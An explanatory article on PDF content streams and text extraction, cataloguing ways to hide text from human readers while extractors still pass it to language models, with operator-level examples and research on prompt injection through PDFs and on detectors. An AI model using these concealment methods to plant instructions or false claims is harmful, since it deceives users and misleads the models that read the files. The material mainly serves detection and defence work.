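# Intra-stream and inter-stream hidden text in PDF files, and why language models read it

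## How a PDF page stores and draws text

Adobe developed the Portable Document Format (PDF) so that a document looks the same on every screen and printer. A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A viewer *renders* the page by carrying out these commands to produce the image that a person sees. An *extractor* reads the same commands to recover a string of characters for search, copying or input to a language model. The two results can differ, and *hidden text* is text that an extractor returns but that a person looking at the rendered page cannot see.

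A PDF page can show only "Payment is due on Friday." while an extractor returns "Payment is due on Friday. This sentence is HIDDEN." The file stores both sentences as ordinary text. The only difference is that a command before the second one switches on text rendering mode 3, which the PDF Association (2023), the industry body for the format, lists as invisible but still selectable and searchable. The viewer moves past the space the second sentence would fill without painting anything. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that an extractor may return unpainted words along with painted ones if it decodes the text commands without tracking such settings.

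This matters for language models because a chatbot that accepts PDFs typically converts them to text first, and the user does not ordinarily see that text. Indirect prompt injection steers a language model through instructions that someone has put in material the model processes, such as a web page, an email or a PDF, rather than in the user's request. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *IntraGuard*, describe its goal as hijacking the model's behaviour so that the planted words override what the user asked for. Hidden text can deliver such instructions, but it can also deliver false statements. The strings planted in Liu and Ming's tests are claims and answers to questions, not commands.

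### From the file to the page

ISO 32000-1 (ISO, 2008), the standard for PDF 1.7, defines how a PDF page stores and draws text. ISO confirmed it as current in 2023. A newer edition, PDF 2.0, keeps the same basic structure.

A simple PDF file has four parts. The header is a line that gives the version, such as `%PDF-1.7`. The body holds numbered objects, such as pages, fonts, images and blocks of drawing commands. The cross-reference table gives each object's position in bytes from the start of the file. The trailer, at the end, identifies the object from which a program can reach all the others.

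A program should start reading a PDF file at the end. According to the PDF Association's *Syntax*, a list of corrections to PDF 2.0, the last line is the marker `%%EOF`, the line before it gives the byte position of the cross-reference table, and the trailer comes before that. The trailer points to a root object called the catalog, which points to the page tree, whose leaves are page objects, one for each page. This layout lets a program open page 900 of a long document without reading the earlier pages.

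It also means that an object's place in the file doesn't affect where its contents appear on the page. A program can also change a document by adding to the end of the file. It appends the new or altered objects, then another cross-reference section that lists only those objects, and leaves the original bytes unchanged.

Here is a page object, adapted from a test file of PDFium, the open-source PDF library in Google's Chrome browser:

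```
3 0 obj
<< /Type /Page
   /Parent 2 0 R
   /MediaBox [0 0 100 100]
   /Resources << /Font << /F1 5 0 R >> >>
   /Contents 4 0 R >>
endobj
```

`5 0 R` refers to object 5 (the zero is a generation number, which rarely matters). `Parent` points back to the page tree. `MediaBox` gives the edges of the page in points (1/72 inch), so this page is a square about 1.4 inches on each side. Coordinates start at the lower left corner, and y increases upwards. A page object can inherit `MediaBox` and `Resources` from the page tree instead of having its own entries.

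`Resources` is a lookup table. A drawing command cannot refer to an object by number, so it uses a short name, which the table maps to the object. Here `F1` stands for object 5, the font Helvetica. These names are local, according to the standard's clause *Content Streams and Resources*. In another PDFium test file, `F1` is Times-Roman, and two pages of one document can also use `F1` for different fonts.

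The `Contents` entry points to the page's drawing commands. A page without this entry is blank. In the example, the entry refers to object 4, a *stream object*, which consists of a short dictionary followed by a block of bytes. Programs usually compress those bytes, so a PDF opened in a text editor tends to show gibberish instead of the page's text.

### One stream object or several

`Contents` may hold a single reference, as above, or an array of them. The page object in PDFium's *hello_world_split_streams.pdf* has an array, `/Contents [6 0 R 7 0 R]`, and a viewer needs both streams to draw the page.

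When an array lists several streams for a page, the standard's clause *Document Structure* requires the effect to be the same as if the program had joined them all, in order, into one. O'Reilly's *Graphics*, a chapter from a handbook on the format, gives the same rule. The *content stream* is therefore the whole sequence of commands that paints a page, and stream objects are the containers that hold it.

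A break between streams may fall only between lexical tokens, so it cannot split a number or an operator's name, but it need not match any division in the page's content and can come in the middle of a paragraph. Settings also carry over from one stream to the next. Under the corrections in the PDF Association's *Graphics*, the operators that save and restore settings must balance either within one stream or across the whole array. The commands in the second stream may therefore start with the colour and coordinates that the first left in force.

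A program that opens a PDF and saves it again may merge an array of ten stream objects into one without changing how the page looks. The number of stream objects therefore depends on which programs wrote the file and how, and a viewer can ignore it. The number may matter to someone looking for hidden text, because that text can be in an added stream object, which Ma and colleagues call *inter-stream*, or among the commands of an existing one, which they call *intra-stream*.

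### Settings, positions and sizes

In a content stream, each operator follows its operands, whereas most programming languages put a function's name before its arguments. The viewer executes the commands in order, so where two opaque marks overlap, the later one covers the earlier.

The viewer keeps a *graphics state* between commands, which holds the current colour, font, font size, text rendering mode, coordinate system and other values. The operator `q` saves a copy of this state and `Q` restores it. For example, a program might write `q`, then `0.5 0 0 0.5 0 0 cm`, then some drawing commands, then `Q`. The operator `cm` changes the coordinate system. Here it halves the scale, so everything drawn between `cm` and `Q` appears at half size and half as far from the corner of the page. `Q` then restores the old scale.

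Commands that show text have to stand inside a *text object*, which runs from the operator `BT` (begin text) to `ET` (end text). The PDFium test file has two of them, and without its tagging lines the first is five lines long:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
1 0 0 1 20 50 Tm
(Hello) Tj
ET
```

`BT` opens the text object and resets the text position to the origin, which on this page is the lower left corner.

`Tf` selects the font `F1` at size 12. This changes the graphics state, so the font stays selected after `ET` until another command replaces it or a `Q` restores an earlier one.

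`Tm` sets the *text matrix*, which controls where text goes and how large or slanted it is. Its six numbers, a to f, map a point (x, y) to (ax + cy + e, bx + dy + f). In `1 0 0 1 20 50 Tm`, the first four numbers leave the text unscaled and unrotated, and the last two move the starting point to x = 20, y = 50. Each `Tm` replaces the previous text matrix.

`Tj` draws the string in brackets, so *Hello* appears in 12-point Helvetica, starting 20 points from the left edge of the page with its baseline 50 points above the bottom. `ET` ends the text object and discards the text matrix.

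As the viewer paints each glyph (the drawn shape of a character), it moves the text position to the right. The standard's clause *Text Objects* gives the distance for horizontal writing as

tx = ((w0 − Tj/1000) × Tfs + Tc + Tw) × Th

where w0 is the width of the glyph as a fraction of the font size, Tfs is the font size, Tc and Tw are any extra spacing between characters and words, and Th is a horizontal stretch, normally 1. The term Tj is a position adjustment, which is zero in this example. The five letters of *Hello* have a combined width of 2.278 in Helvetica, which at size 12 makes 27.34 points, so the word ends at x = 47.34.

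The second text object is the same except that its string is *World* and its `Tm` line has 50 in place of 20. *World* therefore starts at x = 50, y = 50, and is also set at 12 points. This leaves a gap of 2.66 points, which a person sees as a space between two words. Neither string contains a space character, so an extractor has to guess the space from the coordinates.

A program could have placed the second word with `Td` instead of opening a new text object. `Td` moves by an offset from the start of the current line, not from the end of the last word, so the command after *Hello* would be `30 0 Td`, which moves from x = 20 to x = 50.

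To get the size of the letters, the viewer multiplies the number before `Tf` (the font size) by the text matrix and then by the coordinate system that `cm` has set. Replacing the second and third lines above with `/F1 1 Tf` and `12 0 0 12 20 50 Tm` draws an identical *Hello*, although the nominal font size is now 1. If the original five lines were between the `q` and `Q` of the earlier example, they would draw the word at 6 points, starting at (10, 25). A checking program that reads only the operand of `Tf` can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the size.

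`TJ` is the version of `Tj` that typesetting programs use for fine adjustments. It takes an array in which strings alternate with numbers, such as `[(A) 120 (W)] TJ`. The numbers are in thousandths of the font size, and the viewer *subtracts* them from the current position. At 12 points, 120 thousandths is

120 / 1000 × 12 = 1.44 points

so the position moves back by 1.44 points before the W. A capital A in Helvetica is 8.00 points wide at this size. The W thus starts 6.56 points after the start of the A, and the slanting sides of the two letters fit together more closely. A negative number moves the position to the right, which is another way to open a gap between words without storing a space.

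### Codes, glyphs and order

A viewer reads the string `(Hello)` as five bytes with the values 72, 101, 108, 108 and 111. Each byte is a *character code*, which the viewer looks up in the font's encoding to find the glyph to paint. The PDF Association's list of operators simplifies this slightly by describing these strings as made up of glyph IDs, but under the standard the font still has to turn each code into a glyph. Fonts with large character sets, such as those for Chinese or Japanese, can use several bytes for one code, and a table called a CMap determines where each code ends.

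The word is legible in the example only because the encoding happens to match ASCII, the common numbering of Latin letters. A program that builds a font for a single document might instead assign code 1 to the shape H, 2 to e, 3 to l and 4 to o. The string would hold the bytes 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and the page would look the same. A viewer can draw the shapes without identifying the letters they stand for, but an extractor has to identify them from other data in the font, chiefly a table called the ToUnicode map if there is one.

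The way a program divides text into strings doesn't change how the page looks. A viewer draws the same word from one `Tj` command with the string *HIDDEN* as from six `Tj` commands with one letter each, but a search of the decompressed bytes for the whole word would find it only in the first case.

*Text Objects* also allows strings on the page "in any order". Each string has its own coordinates, so the PDFium file could draw *World* before *Hello* and the page would look the same. A note in the *Text Objects* clause adds that search and extraction work significantly better when strings are long and follow natural reading order, but this is advice to people who write PDF software, and a file that doesn't follow it is still valid.

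Liu and Ming built a test page that uses this freedom. It shows six letters, all visible, in two columns and three rows, and a person reading across the rows gets A B C D E F. The content stream draws the whole left column before the right one, so an extractor that follows the order of the commands returns A C E B D F. An extractor that uses the positions of the glyphs may return the letters in the order a person reads them.

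## How text extraction differs from what the page shows

The PDFium test page has *Hello* at x = 20 and *World* at x = 50. A third text object could place the word *HIDDEN* below them, at x = 20, y = 30, in 12-point Helvetica and text rendering mode 3. A viewer would then show two words and a simple extractor would return three, with both programs working as their developers intended.

### From commands to pixels

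To draw the H of *Hello*, the viewer takes the glyph's outline, a set of curves, from the font, then scales and positions it. It cuts away anything outside the clipping path, the boundary within which marks can appear, and fills the rest with the current colour, which is black unless a command has changed it. If that colour is partly transparent, the viewer blends it with whatever lies beneath. A later command may still cover the letter.

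The result is a grid of pixels. At 144 pixels to the inch, this page is 200 pixels wide and 200 high. Each pixel has only a colour, so the grid has no record that some of the black pixels form an H.

The viewer paints nothing for *HIDDEN*, but the corrections in the PDF Association's *9. Text* require it to advance the text position as usual. In Helvetica, the six letters have a combined width of 3.833 times the font size, so at 12 points the position moves 46 points, from x = 20 to x = 66. The word therefore has a position on the page, and an extractor that uses coordinates can place it in a line like any other word.

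### From codes to characters

An extractor reads the same strings but doesn't use the glyph outlines. Its job, according to the standard's clause *9.10 Extraction of Text Content*, is to find the meaning of the text "as opposed to its rendered appearance". The clause uses Unicode for this, which numbers characters rather than glyphs, so H is U+0048 in every font.

A program can turn a character code into a Unicode value by three methods, in this order of priority:

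1. If the font has a ToUnicode map, look up the code there.
2. If a simple font (one with single-byte codes) has a standard encoding or standard glyph names, find the glyph's name and look it up in the Adobe Glyph List, a published table of names and Unicode values.
3. If a composite font (the kind for large character sets) uses one of the standard Chinese, Japanese or Korean collections, find the character's number in that collection and convert it with a published table.

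If all of these methods fail, the standard lets the program choose a value itself. In Liu and Ming's account, the last step is to treat the raw code as if it were already a Unicode number. The standard allows this but doesn't require it, so two extractors can return different characters from the same file.

In the test page's Helvetica, code 72 has the glyph name `H`, which the Adobe Glyph List maps to U+0048. The custom font described earlier, in which code 1 draws an H, needs a ToUnicode map from code 1 to U+0048. If the font has no map and its glyph names are arbitrary labels such as `g1`, an extractor that falls back on the raw code returns U+0001, a control character.

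The clause's example is a Japanese font whose strings contain only two-byte glyph numbers. Its ToUnicode map assigns the hexadecimal codes 0000 to 005E to the characters U+0020 to U+007E, so code 0028 becomes U+0048, again an H. Code 0061 becomes three characters, f, f and l, because the font draws them as one joined shape. Without the map, an extractor would have no information about which characters these glyphs represent.

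A viewer doesn't use the ToUnicode map to draw text, so someone can alter the map to make visible letters extract as different ones. An ActualText entry can likewise replace the extracted text for a whole span.

### Spaces, lines and reading order

The extractor must still divide the characters into words. The gap between *Hello* and *World* is 2.66 points, narrower than the 3.34-point width of a Helvetica space at this size. An extractor that inserts a space only for gaps at least as wide as a Helvetica space returns *HelloWorld*. If it accepts gaps half as wide, it returns *Hello World*, but it may also split words with loose letter spacing.

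*Extract Text from a PDF*, a documentation page for the open-source Python library pypdf, shows the opposite case, in which the extractor has to ignore the gaps between pieces of text and rely on the spaces in the strings. The sentence "This is a test document by Ethan Nelson." comes from a single `TJ` array that breaks *document* into five pieces. The adjustments between the pieces range from −5 to 13 thousandths of the font size, at most 0.16 points in 12-point type.

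An extractor can find lines by grouping characters that have about the same y coordinate. On the test page this gives *Hello World* and, below it, *HIDDEN*. Ordering the lines is harder. Sorting by position, row by row, works for Liu and Ming's six letters, but on a newspaper page it would join each line of the left column to the line beside it in the right column.

Some questions about how to extract text have no agreed answer. Examples in the pypdf documentation include whether a figure's text should interrupt the paragraph around it and where footnotes should go when a program extracts several pages. Tagged PDFs give an extractor more information because they label headings and paragraphs. In an untagged file, a table may be only words at certain coordinates.

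### Why extractors keep text that nobody can see

An extractor has to track the font, its size and the matrices to place words, but it can ignore colour, opacity, the clipping path and anything that later commands draw on top. Checking whether any of these hides a word also takes a lot of computation, because in general the extractor would have to render the page. For example, to tell that a word is white on white, it must find the colour behind the word, which may depend on a photograph or on a rectangle drawn by a much earlier command.

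The text rendering mode is a single number and easy to check, but there is a good reason to ignore it, because many useful documents contain unpainted text. A scanner produces a picture of a page, which nobody can search. Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the letters and adds them to the file as text. The code sample *invisible text*, from the PDF software maker PDFlib, places the scanned image, switches to mode 3 and writes the recognised words at matching positions. A search for a word can then highlight the right part of the picture, although the viewer never paints the text.

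This text sits alongside the rest of the page content, as Leanpub's *How can I make the invisible OCR information on a scanned PDF* explains. People often call it an OCR layer, but it isn't a layer in the PDF sense, a group of marks that a viewer can switch on and off. Mode 3 also doesn't prove that a page is a scan. Apryse, another PDF software company, points out that it is a general feature that OCR software often uses.

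Accessibility depends on this text even more than search does. W3C, the web standards body, advises authors who have only a scanned image to run OCR so that the document contains actual text. Another PDFlib sample labels the scanned image as an artifact, PDF's term for anything outside the document's real content, and the invisible words as paragraphs. People who use a screen reader, which reads a document aloud, get the document's content from the unpainted text. Replacement text helps the same readers, for example when the decorated capital at the start of a chapter is a drawing rather than a character.

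An extractor that discarded all text in mode 3, the invisible rendering mode, would return an empty page from a scan whose only text is an OCR layer. An extractor that keeps this text will also return *HIDDEN*. The OCR layer and the hidden text use the same commands, but the words of a genuine OCR layer also appear in the scanned image. A program that reads only text commands can't check for this.

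### From extracted text to the prompt

Ma and colleagues describe four phases between an uploaded PDF and a chatbot's answer: parsing, cleaning, chunking and retrieval. They base this description on common engineering practice and software framework documentation, so a particular commercial service may work differently.

Parsing, the extraction described above, turns the test page into a string of 18 characters, counting the space and the line break. The string doesn't include the colour, size, position or rendering mode of the words. During extraction, pypdf can pass the font, size and matrices of each text fragment to a developer-supplied function, and an example in its documentation shows how to use this to drop headers and footers by their y coordinates. Software that receives only the plain string can't make such a check without going back to the PDF.

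In the cleaning phase, software cuts off the end of a document that is too long and removes duplicated text, headers and watermarks. It may also identify the title, abstract and section headings. These steps can remove hidden text, but not because it is hidden. For example, the length limit may remove a hidden sentence on the last page of a long report, but the same sentence would remain if it were on page 1.

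Chunking divides the text into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs, usually with some overlap. With 1,000-character chunks and a 200-character overlap, for example, characters 801 to 1,000 appear in both the first and second chunks, so a hidden sentence in that range can reach the model through either one. A chunk boundary can also cut a sentence in half. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vector with details such as the file name and page number.

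When the user asks a question, the system converts the question into a vector as well and looks for the chunks closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector c:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The retrieval system scores each chunk as a whole, so if the extractor has put a hidden sentence inside a paragraph that is relevant to the question, the sentence goes into the prompt with that paragraph. A hidden sentence in an unrelated chunk may never reach the model. For this reason, Liu and Ming treat chunking, retrieval and ranking as further stages that affect whether the model receives a payload.

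The last step is to build the prompt. In Ma and colleagues' example, the prompt consists of an instruction to answer the user's query from a set of document excerpts, followed by the chunks and the query. If a chunk contains *Hello World* and *HIDDEN*, the model receives both as ordinary text.

### Text, images or both

All this applies to ingestion stacks that use text extraction. Ma and colleagues concentrate on this design because it is cheaper than processing pages as images. Some products made for language models also use text extraction. Liu and Ming note that tools such as LlamaParse and OpenDataLoader often add extra processing around an ordinary extractor.

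A stack can instead use *page images*, rendering every page and passing the picture to OCR software or a vision model. Neither can pick up *HIDDEN*, because it doesn't change any pixels. This approach takes more computation per page and misreads some characters. pypdf's documentation advises against OCR for files that began as digital text, since an extractor has the character data and won't confuse o, O, 0 and ö. This holds only if the font's data is correct. An extractor avoids these errors because it reads whatever the file contains, which is also why it returns *HIDDEN*.

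A product's name may not reveal whether it reads a PDF's embedded text or an image of the page. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) placed three versions of a sentence above a paper's title, one in ordinary black type, one in white type and one in type too small to notice. Mistral OCR, a document-conversion service, returned all three when given the PDF, but only the ordinary black version when given an image of the page.

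*Hybrid* stacks use both methods. Some choose between them, usually by parsing the text where a page has any and using OCR where it has none, as described in the glossary entry *pdf text extraction* from LlamaIndex, a company that makes software for connecting documents to language models. If a scan contains a single unpainted word, a stack that applies this rule carelessly could extract only that word and never read the picture, because the page does have text. Other hybrids may give the model both the page image and the extracted text, so hidden words still reach it through the text.

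A stack may also switch from page images to text extraction without the user knowing. Liu and Ming padded a one-page test document with harmless filler and uploaded it to Google's Gemini web chat. The answers were consistent with page images at 1, 40 and 80 pages, and with text extraction at 120 pages. Liu and Ming suspect that cost is the reason, because longer documents take more work to render and run through a vision model.

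### When the extracted text is faithful to the page

Liu and Ming define what a faithful extraction would be. For a document D, let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can read on the rendered page, and X(D) the set of claims in the extracted text. (They write Xe(D), because the set depends on the extractor e.) If A \ B stands for the claims in A that are not in B, their two requirements are roughly:

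- *Soundness:* X(D) \ V(D) contains nothing material. The extractor adds no important claim and contradicts none.
- *Completeness:* V(D) \ X(D) contains nothing material. The extractor leaves out no important claim.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result of the task, such as the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. *HIDDEN* violates soundness if the task is to list the words on the test page, but makes no difference if the task is to give the first word.

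Because the definition compares claims rather than strings, it allows for different line breaks and OCR layers. The unpainted words on a good scan repeat what the picture shows, so they add nothing to V(D). But if the OCR software misreads an 8 in a price as a 3, the text violates soundness, even though nobody intended to deceive.

Liu and Ming apply the same two requirements to the model's final answer, where later stages can also introduce errors. For example, if the cleaning software removes a DRAFT watermark from each page of a contract, a user who asks whether the contract is final may get the wrong answer because that word is missing.

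The definition is harder to check than to state because V(D) depends on what people can see. For their tests, Liu and Ming rendered each document in ten programs, inspected the pages by hand, and kept only the documents whose planted claim was invisible in all ten.

According to Liu and Ming, ISO 32000 doesn't require extracted text to match the rendered page. Its section *Extraction of Text Content* describes methods that a program may use to recover characters. A tagged PDF must support at least one of these methods, but the standard allows for fonts with glyphs that a viewer can display but that can't be converted to Unicode. The standard also has no test for whether the extracted text matches the page, because methods for validating files and readers are outside its scope.

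Liu and Ming say whoever builds the ingestion stack must decide which differences between the displayed page and the extracted text are legitimate, and block the rest before the text reaches a model. They don't regard these differences as a defect in PDF. The format is older than language models, and its separate routes to pixels and to characters make search, copying and accessibility possible. Requiring the two to always match exactly would interfere with those uses.

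## Ways of drawing text that readers cannot see

Without any concealment, the text object for the word *HIDDEN* on the test page looks like this:

```
BT
/F1 12 Tf
1 0 0 1 20 30 Tm
(HIDDEN) Tj
ET
```

A viewer draws the word in black below *Hello*. Changing one setting can make the word disappear from the page, but the string in brackets stays the same, so an extractor that only decodes strings still returns it. Liu and Ming catalogue eleven ways to hide text like this, numbered EG04 to EG14 (EG for "extraction gap"). Some leave evidence beside the text, but to detect others, a checking program has to look in a different object or work out how several marks overlap.

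### Colour and opacity

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, reports that the most common method is to give the text the same colour as its background. The command `1 1 1 rg` sets the fill colour to white. If it comes before the text object, the viewer paints all six letters in white on a white background.

The command that sets the text colour stays in the file, but it doesn't prove that anything is hidden, because a white heading on a dark banner needs the same command. It may also be a long way from the text, since a colour stays in force for the text that follows. The colour needed to hide text depends on the background, so on a pale yellow panel the text would have to be pale yellow.

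Software can sometimes read text that people cannot see because its colour nearly matches the background. Murray found that Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, can read text in colour #fefefe on a #ffffff background, a difference of one step out of 255 in each of red, green and blue. PhantomLint therefore blurs low-contrast areas before it runs OCR. An ingestion stack that uses page images could also read such text.

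Zero opacity works on any background. The content stream loads the opacity by name, with a command such as `/GS0 gs`, from a dictionary elsewhere in the file. Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, gives an example of the dictionary:

```
<< /Type /ExtGState /ca 0 /CA 0 >>
```

Here `ca` is the opacity of fills and `CA` that of outlines. In the normal blend mode, a viewer calculates the colour of each pixel inside a letter as

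result = α × text colour + (1 − α) × background colour

where α is the opacity. With α = 0, the result is the background colour. A checker that reads only the content stream finds the name `GS0` and has to follow it through the page's resources to find the zero. Transparency is common in ordinary files, for example in watermarks, as OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* notes, but a watermark has an opacity above zero.

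Jin, Sung and colleagues (2025) point out in *TrapDoc* that transparent text still takes up space, and that a person can select it or find it with a search.

### Rendering modes 3 and 7

The command `3 Tr` selects text rendering mode 3, which makes text invisible. Docotic's programmer documentation page *Enum PdfTextRenderingMode* lists all eight modes. Modes 0 to 3 respectively fill the letters, outline them, do both or do neither. Modes 4 to 7 do the same and also add the letter shapes to the clipping path.

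Mode 7 paints no letters but turns them into a stencil. After `ET`, anything the page draws appears only inside the letter shapes, until a `Q` restores the earlier clipping path. Without that `Q`, most of what the page draws afterwards would disappear. A designer can use mode 7 to show a photograph inside the letters of a headline. *HIDDEN* stays invisible in this mode only if no command paints through the stencil.

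Under the PDF Association's corrections, the text position advances in mode 7 as it does in mode 3, so the word keeps its place in the line.

The number before `Tr` is easy to find, but OCR software uses mode 3 for the text of scanned pages. The mode also has no effect on Type 3 fonts, whose glyphs are small drawing programs, according to Adobe's manual for PDF 1.7 (in a copy hosted by VeryPDF). A checker that treated every string after `3 Tr` as hidden could therefore flag Type 3 text that a viewer following this manual paints as usual.

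### Text that is too small, flat or narrow

The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026) includes a page with a sentence in 1-point type, which a reader can just make out. At that size, the word *HIDDEN* is 3.8 points wide and its letters are about a quarter of a millimetre high. At 0.1 points, the word is narrower than one pixel on a 144-pixel-per-inch screen. Murray notes that tiny text can also look like a short straight line, which a reader may overlook.

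To find such text, a checker needs the *effective font size*, the size at which the viewer actually draws the letters, and not just the number before `Tf`. The PDF Association's corrections give the full calculation, which produces a text rendering matrix:

```
       | Tfs × Th   0      0 |
Trm =  | 0          Tfs    0 |  ×  Tm  ×  CTM
       | 0          Trise  1 |
```

Tfs and Th are again the font size and the horizontal stretch. Trise is a vertical shift, used in superscripts for example, and CTM is the coordinate system that `cm` changes.

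Suppose that the text object for *HIDDEN* keeps `/F1 12 Tf` but has `0.01 0 0 0.01 20 30 Tm` in its third line. With no stretch, shift or `cm`, the calculation is

```
| 12  0   0 |     | 0.01  0     0 |     | 0.12  0     0 |
| 0   12  0 |  ×  | 0     0.01  0 |  =  | 0     0.12  0 |
| 0   0   1 |     | 20    30    1 |     | 20    30    1 |
```

The effective size is 0.12 points, while a checker that reads only `Tf` records 12.

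Looking at one entry of the final matrix isn't enough either. A label that runs up the vertical axis of a chart might use `/F1 12 Tf` and `0 1 -1 0 20 30 Tm`. The middle entry of the result, which was 0.12 above, is now 0, although the label is perfectly legible. If a, b, c and d are the four entries at the top left, read row by row, the height of text that isn't slanted is

√(c² + d²) = √((−12)² + 0²) = 12 points

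A text matrix can also flatten letters. `1 0 0 0 20 30 Tm` puts every part of every letter at y coordinate 30, so the word collapses onto its baseline. The word still takes up 46 points of the line, and an extractor that ignores the shape of the letters returns it as usual. Flat text can be visible in some rendering modes, because parts of a glyph with no visible area when filled can show up when outlined, according to a note in the PDF Association's corrections. For example, a line of zero length with round ends becomes a dot as wide as the pen.

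The operator `Tz` scales text horizontally by a percentage. The command `0.1 Tz` sets the scaling factor Th to 0.001, so the letters of *HIDDEN* keep their height but the word is only 0.046 points wide. Because `Tz` also scales the movement of the text position, any text that follows starts almost where *HIDDEN* began. Ordinary documents use `Tz` with moderate values, such as `95 Tz` to fit a long line into a column.

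### Text that is off the page, clipped or covered

`1 0 0 1 20 -30 Tm` places the word below the bottom edge of the page. The viewer draws only what falls inside the page, but an extractor may return text from any position.

A page can also have a `CropBox`, which limits how much of it a viewer shows. Adding `/CropBox [0 40 100 100]` to the test page hides *HIDDEN* at its original position, because the tops of its capitals reach only y = 38.6. *Hello* and *World* stay visible at y = 50. The text commands stay the same, so a checker that reads only the content stream would find nothing unusual.

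Murray notes that pdftotext, a widely used extractor, leaves out text beyond the `MediaBox`, the full extent of the page. Such an extractor can still read text that is inside the `MediaBox` but hidden from people because it falls outside the `CropBox`, the area that viewers display.

The checker needs to compare the word's final position with these boxes. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), a collection of generated PDFs for testing detectors, counts both off-page text and negative coordinates. A negative coordinate is weaker evidence because `cm` may have moved the origin. For example, after `1 0 0 1 0 60 cm`, text at y = −30 appears at y = 30.

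Clipping hides text that is on the page. The line below, placed before the text object, limits all later drawing to a small square in the lower left corner:

```
0 0 10 10 re W n
```

`re` defines the square, `W` makes it the clipping path, and `n` ends the path without painting it. *HIDDEN* starts at x = 20, outside the square, so the viewer shows none of it. Murray describes a variant in which the clipping rectangle has no area. Liu and Ming list clipping among the mechanisms for which they found no counterpart in seven earlier works. Those works didn't include PhantomLint, which Murray had already tested on a PDF that used clipping.

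Most clipping is legitimate. Datalogics, a maker of PDF software, gives the example of removing the background from a photograph. To find text hidden by clipping, a checker has to track every clipping path in force and compare it with the position of each string.

*Covering* needs no change to the text or to any setting before it. A white rectangle drawn after the original text object is enough:

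```
1 1 1 rg
15 25 60 20 re f
```

If these two lines came before the text object, and another command then set the colour back to black, the word would appear on top of the rectangle. A mark therefore covers text only if it is drawn after the text, overlaps it and is opaque. An image can also cover text, as The Eclectic Light Company shows with a sentence behind a screenshot.

Someone who draws a black bar over a name without deleting the name hides text in the file by accident. In Wermelinger's example of a proper redaction, the program removes the word from the string and paints the bar.

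### Switched-off layers

PDF's layers, formally called optional content groups, let a document hold several versions of its content, such as a building plan with the wiring and plumbing on separate layers. To put *HIDDEN* on a layer, a program encloses its text object between `/OC /L1 BDC` and `EMC`, where `L1` stands for the layer. The document's catalog can list that layer as off by default.

If a word is on a layer that is off, the viewer doesn't display it until somebody switches the layer on. This setting is stored in the document's catalog, separately from the page's drawing commands. Some extractors also apply it. According to Murray, pdftotext ignores text on a layer that is off, so this method can hide the word from software as well as from the reader.

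### Zero-size text inside visible words

Jin and colleagues built TrapDoc to catch people who hand an assignment to a chatbot without reading it. The program inserts invisible fragments, which they call *phantom tokens*, between pieces of visible text. Promptfoo's *Phantom Token User Deception*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the same work.

TrapDoc finds each command that shows text, splits its string into short segments and puts text with a font size of 0 between them. With the inert word, the result looks like this:

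```
(Hel) Tj
/F1 0 Tf
(HIDDEN) Tj
/F1 12 Tf
(lo) Tj
```

The formula for how far each glyph moves the text position shows why the visible word stays intact. At font size 0 it becomes

tx = (Tc + Tw) × Th

which is zero unless the page uses extra spacing between characters or words. All six letters of *HIDDEN* are at x = 38, and so is the start of *lo*. A viewer therefore draws an unbroken *Hello*, while an extractor that follows the order of the commands returns *HelHIDDENlo*. If the page added half a point after each character, the six unseen letters would push *lo* 3 points to the right and leave a visible gap.

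A `TJ` array can contain only strings and numbers, so the font size can't change inside it. To insert zero-size text, a program has to split the array in two and put the text between the halves. Short strings alone don't indicate tampering, but a font size of 0 in the middle of a word is much harder to explain without it.

Jin and colleagues report that most viewers, including Adobe Reader, Chrome and Apple's Preview, don't display this text, and that people can't find it by dragging over it or searching. They also see an advantage in being able to put a phantom token exactly where it changes the meaning, whereas text behind an image tends to be extracted at the beginning or end of a paragraph, where it is less likely to alter a particular sentence. In one of their examples, inserting *non-* before "prime numbers" turns a request for primes into a request for all the other numbers.

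TrapDoc's full method uses a language model to write a false version of a passage, then alternates short pieces of the original and the false version. The extracted text can be as garbled as "ha for te hate sp meme ee". In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, this cut the share of programming tasks solved at the first attempt to single-digit percentages. Inserting the description of an unrelated task cut that share to zero. Both methods also lowered surface similarity scores, which Jin and colleagues wanted to keep high so that the wrong answers would still look plausible.

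### A hidden paragraph or a hidden suffix

Most of these methods can hide either a whole paragraph or a few characters at the end of a visible line. Liu and Ming tested both. In the paragraph version, a news article contains an unseen claim, and the attack succeeds if the model repeats the claim in a summary. In the suffix version, the page shows "Review code: LARK-27" and the unseen characters *XQ9* follow the code. A model that answers "LARK-27XQ9" has read the extracted text correctly, but a reader sees only "LARK-27" on the page.

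A hidden paragraph has a meaning of its own, so a filter or a person reading the extracted text may notice that it doesn't belong. It may also end up in a chunk that the system never retrieves. A hidden suffix such as *XQ9* means nothing on its own, and it normally ends up in the same chunk as the visible code it is attached to. One service in Liu and Ming's tests suppressed most of the separate hidden paragraphs but let through most of the suffixes.

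However, the suffix has to appear in the right place in the extracted text. Liu and Ming gave a suffix with a flattened text matrix to seven programs that load PDFs for language models. Four returned LARK-27XQ9, and the other three returned XQ9LARK-27, LARK-27X and LARK-27 with no suffix. Their main tests include suffix versions of every concealment except off-page text and the flattened matrix, nine of the eleven in total.

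Both a suffix and a paragraph can be placed in either an added stream or the page's original one. A suffix in an added stream has coordinates that put it at the end of the visible line. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's generator treats the text's position, the way it is drawn and the choice of a new or existing stream as separate options, and excludes combinations that would leave the text visible.

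### The same features in ordinary documents

| Concealment | What decides whether the text is visible | Legitimate use of the same feature |
|---|---|---|
| Background-coloured text (EG05) | Fill colour compared with the colour beneath it | White headings on dark banners |
| Zero opacity (EG08) | `ca` and `CA` in the graphics state dictionary | Watermarks, at partial opacity |
| Mode 3 (EG04) | The number before `Tr` | Searchable text on scanned pages |
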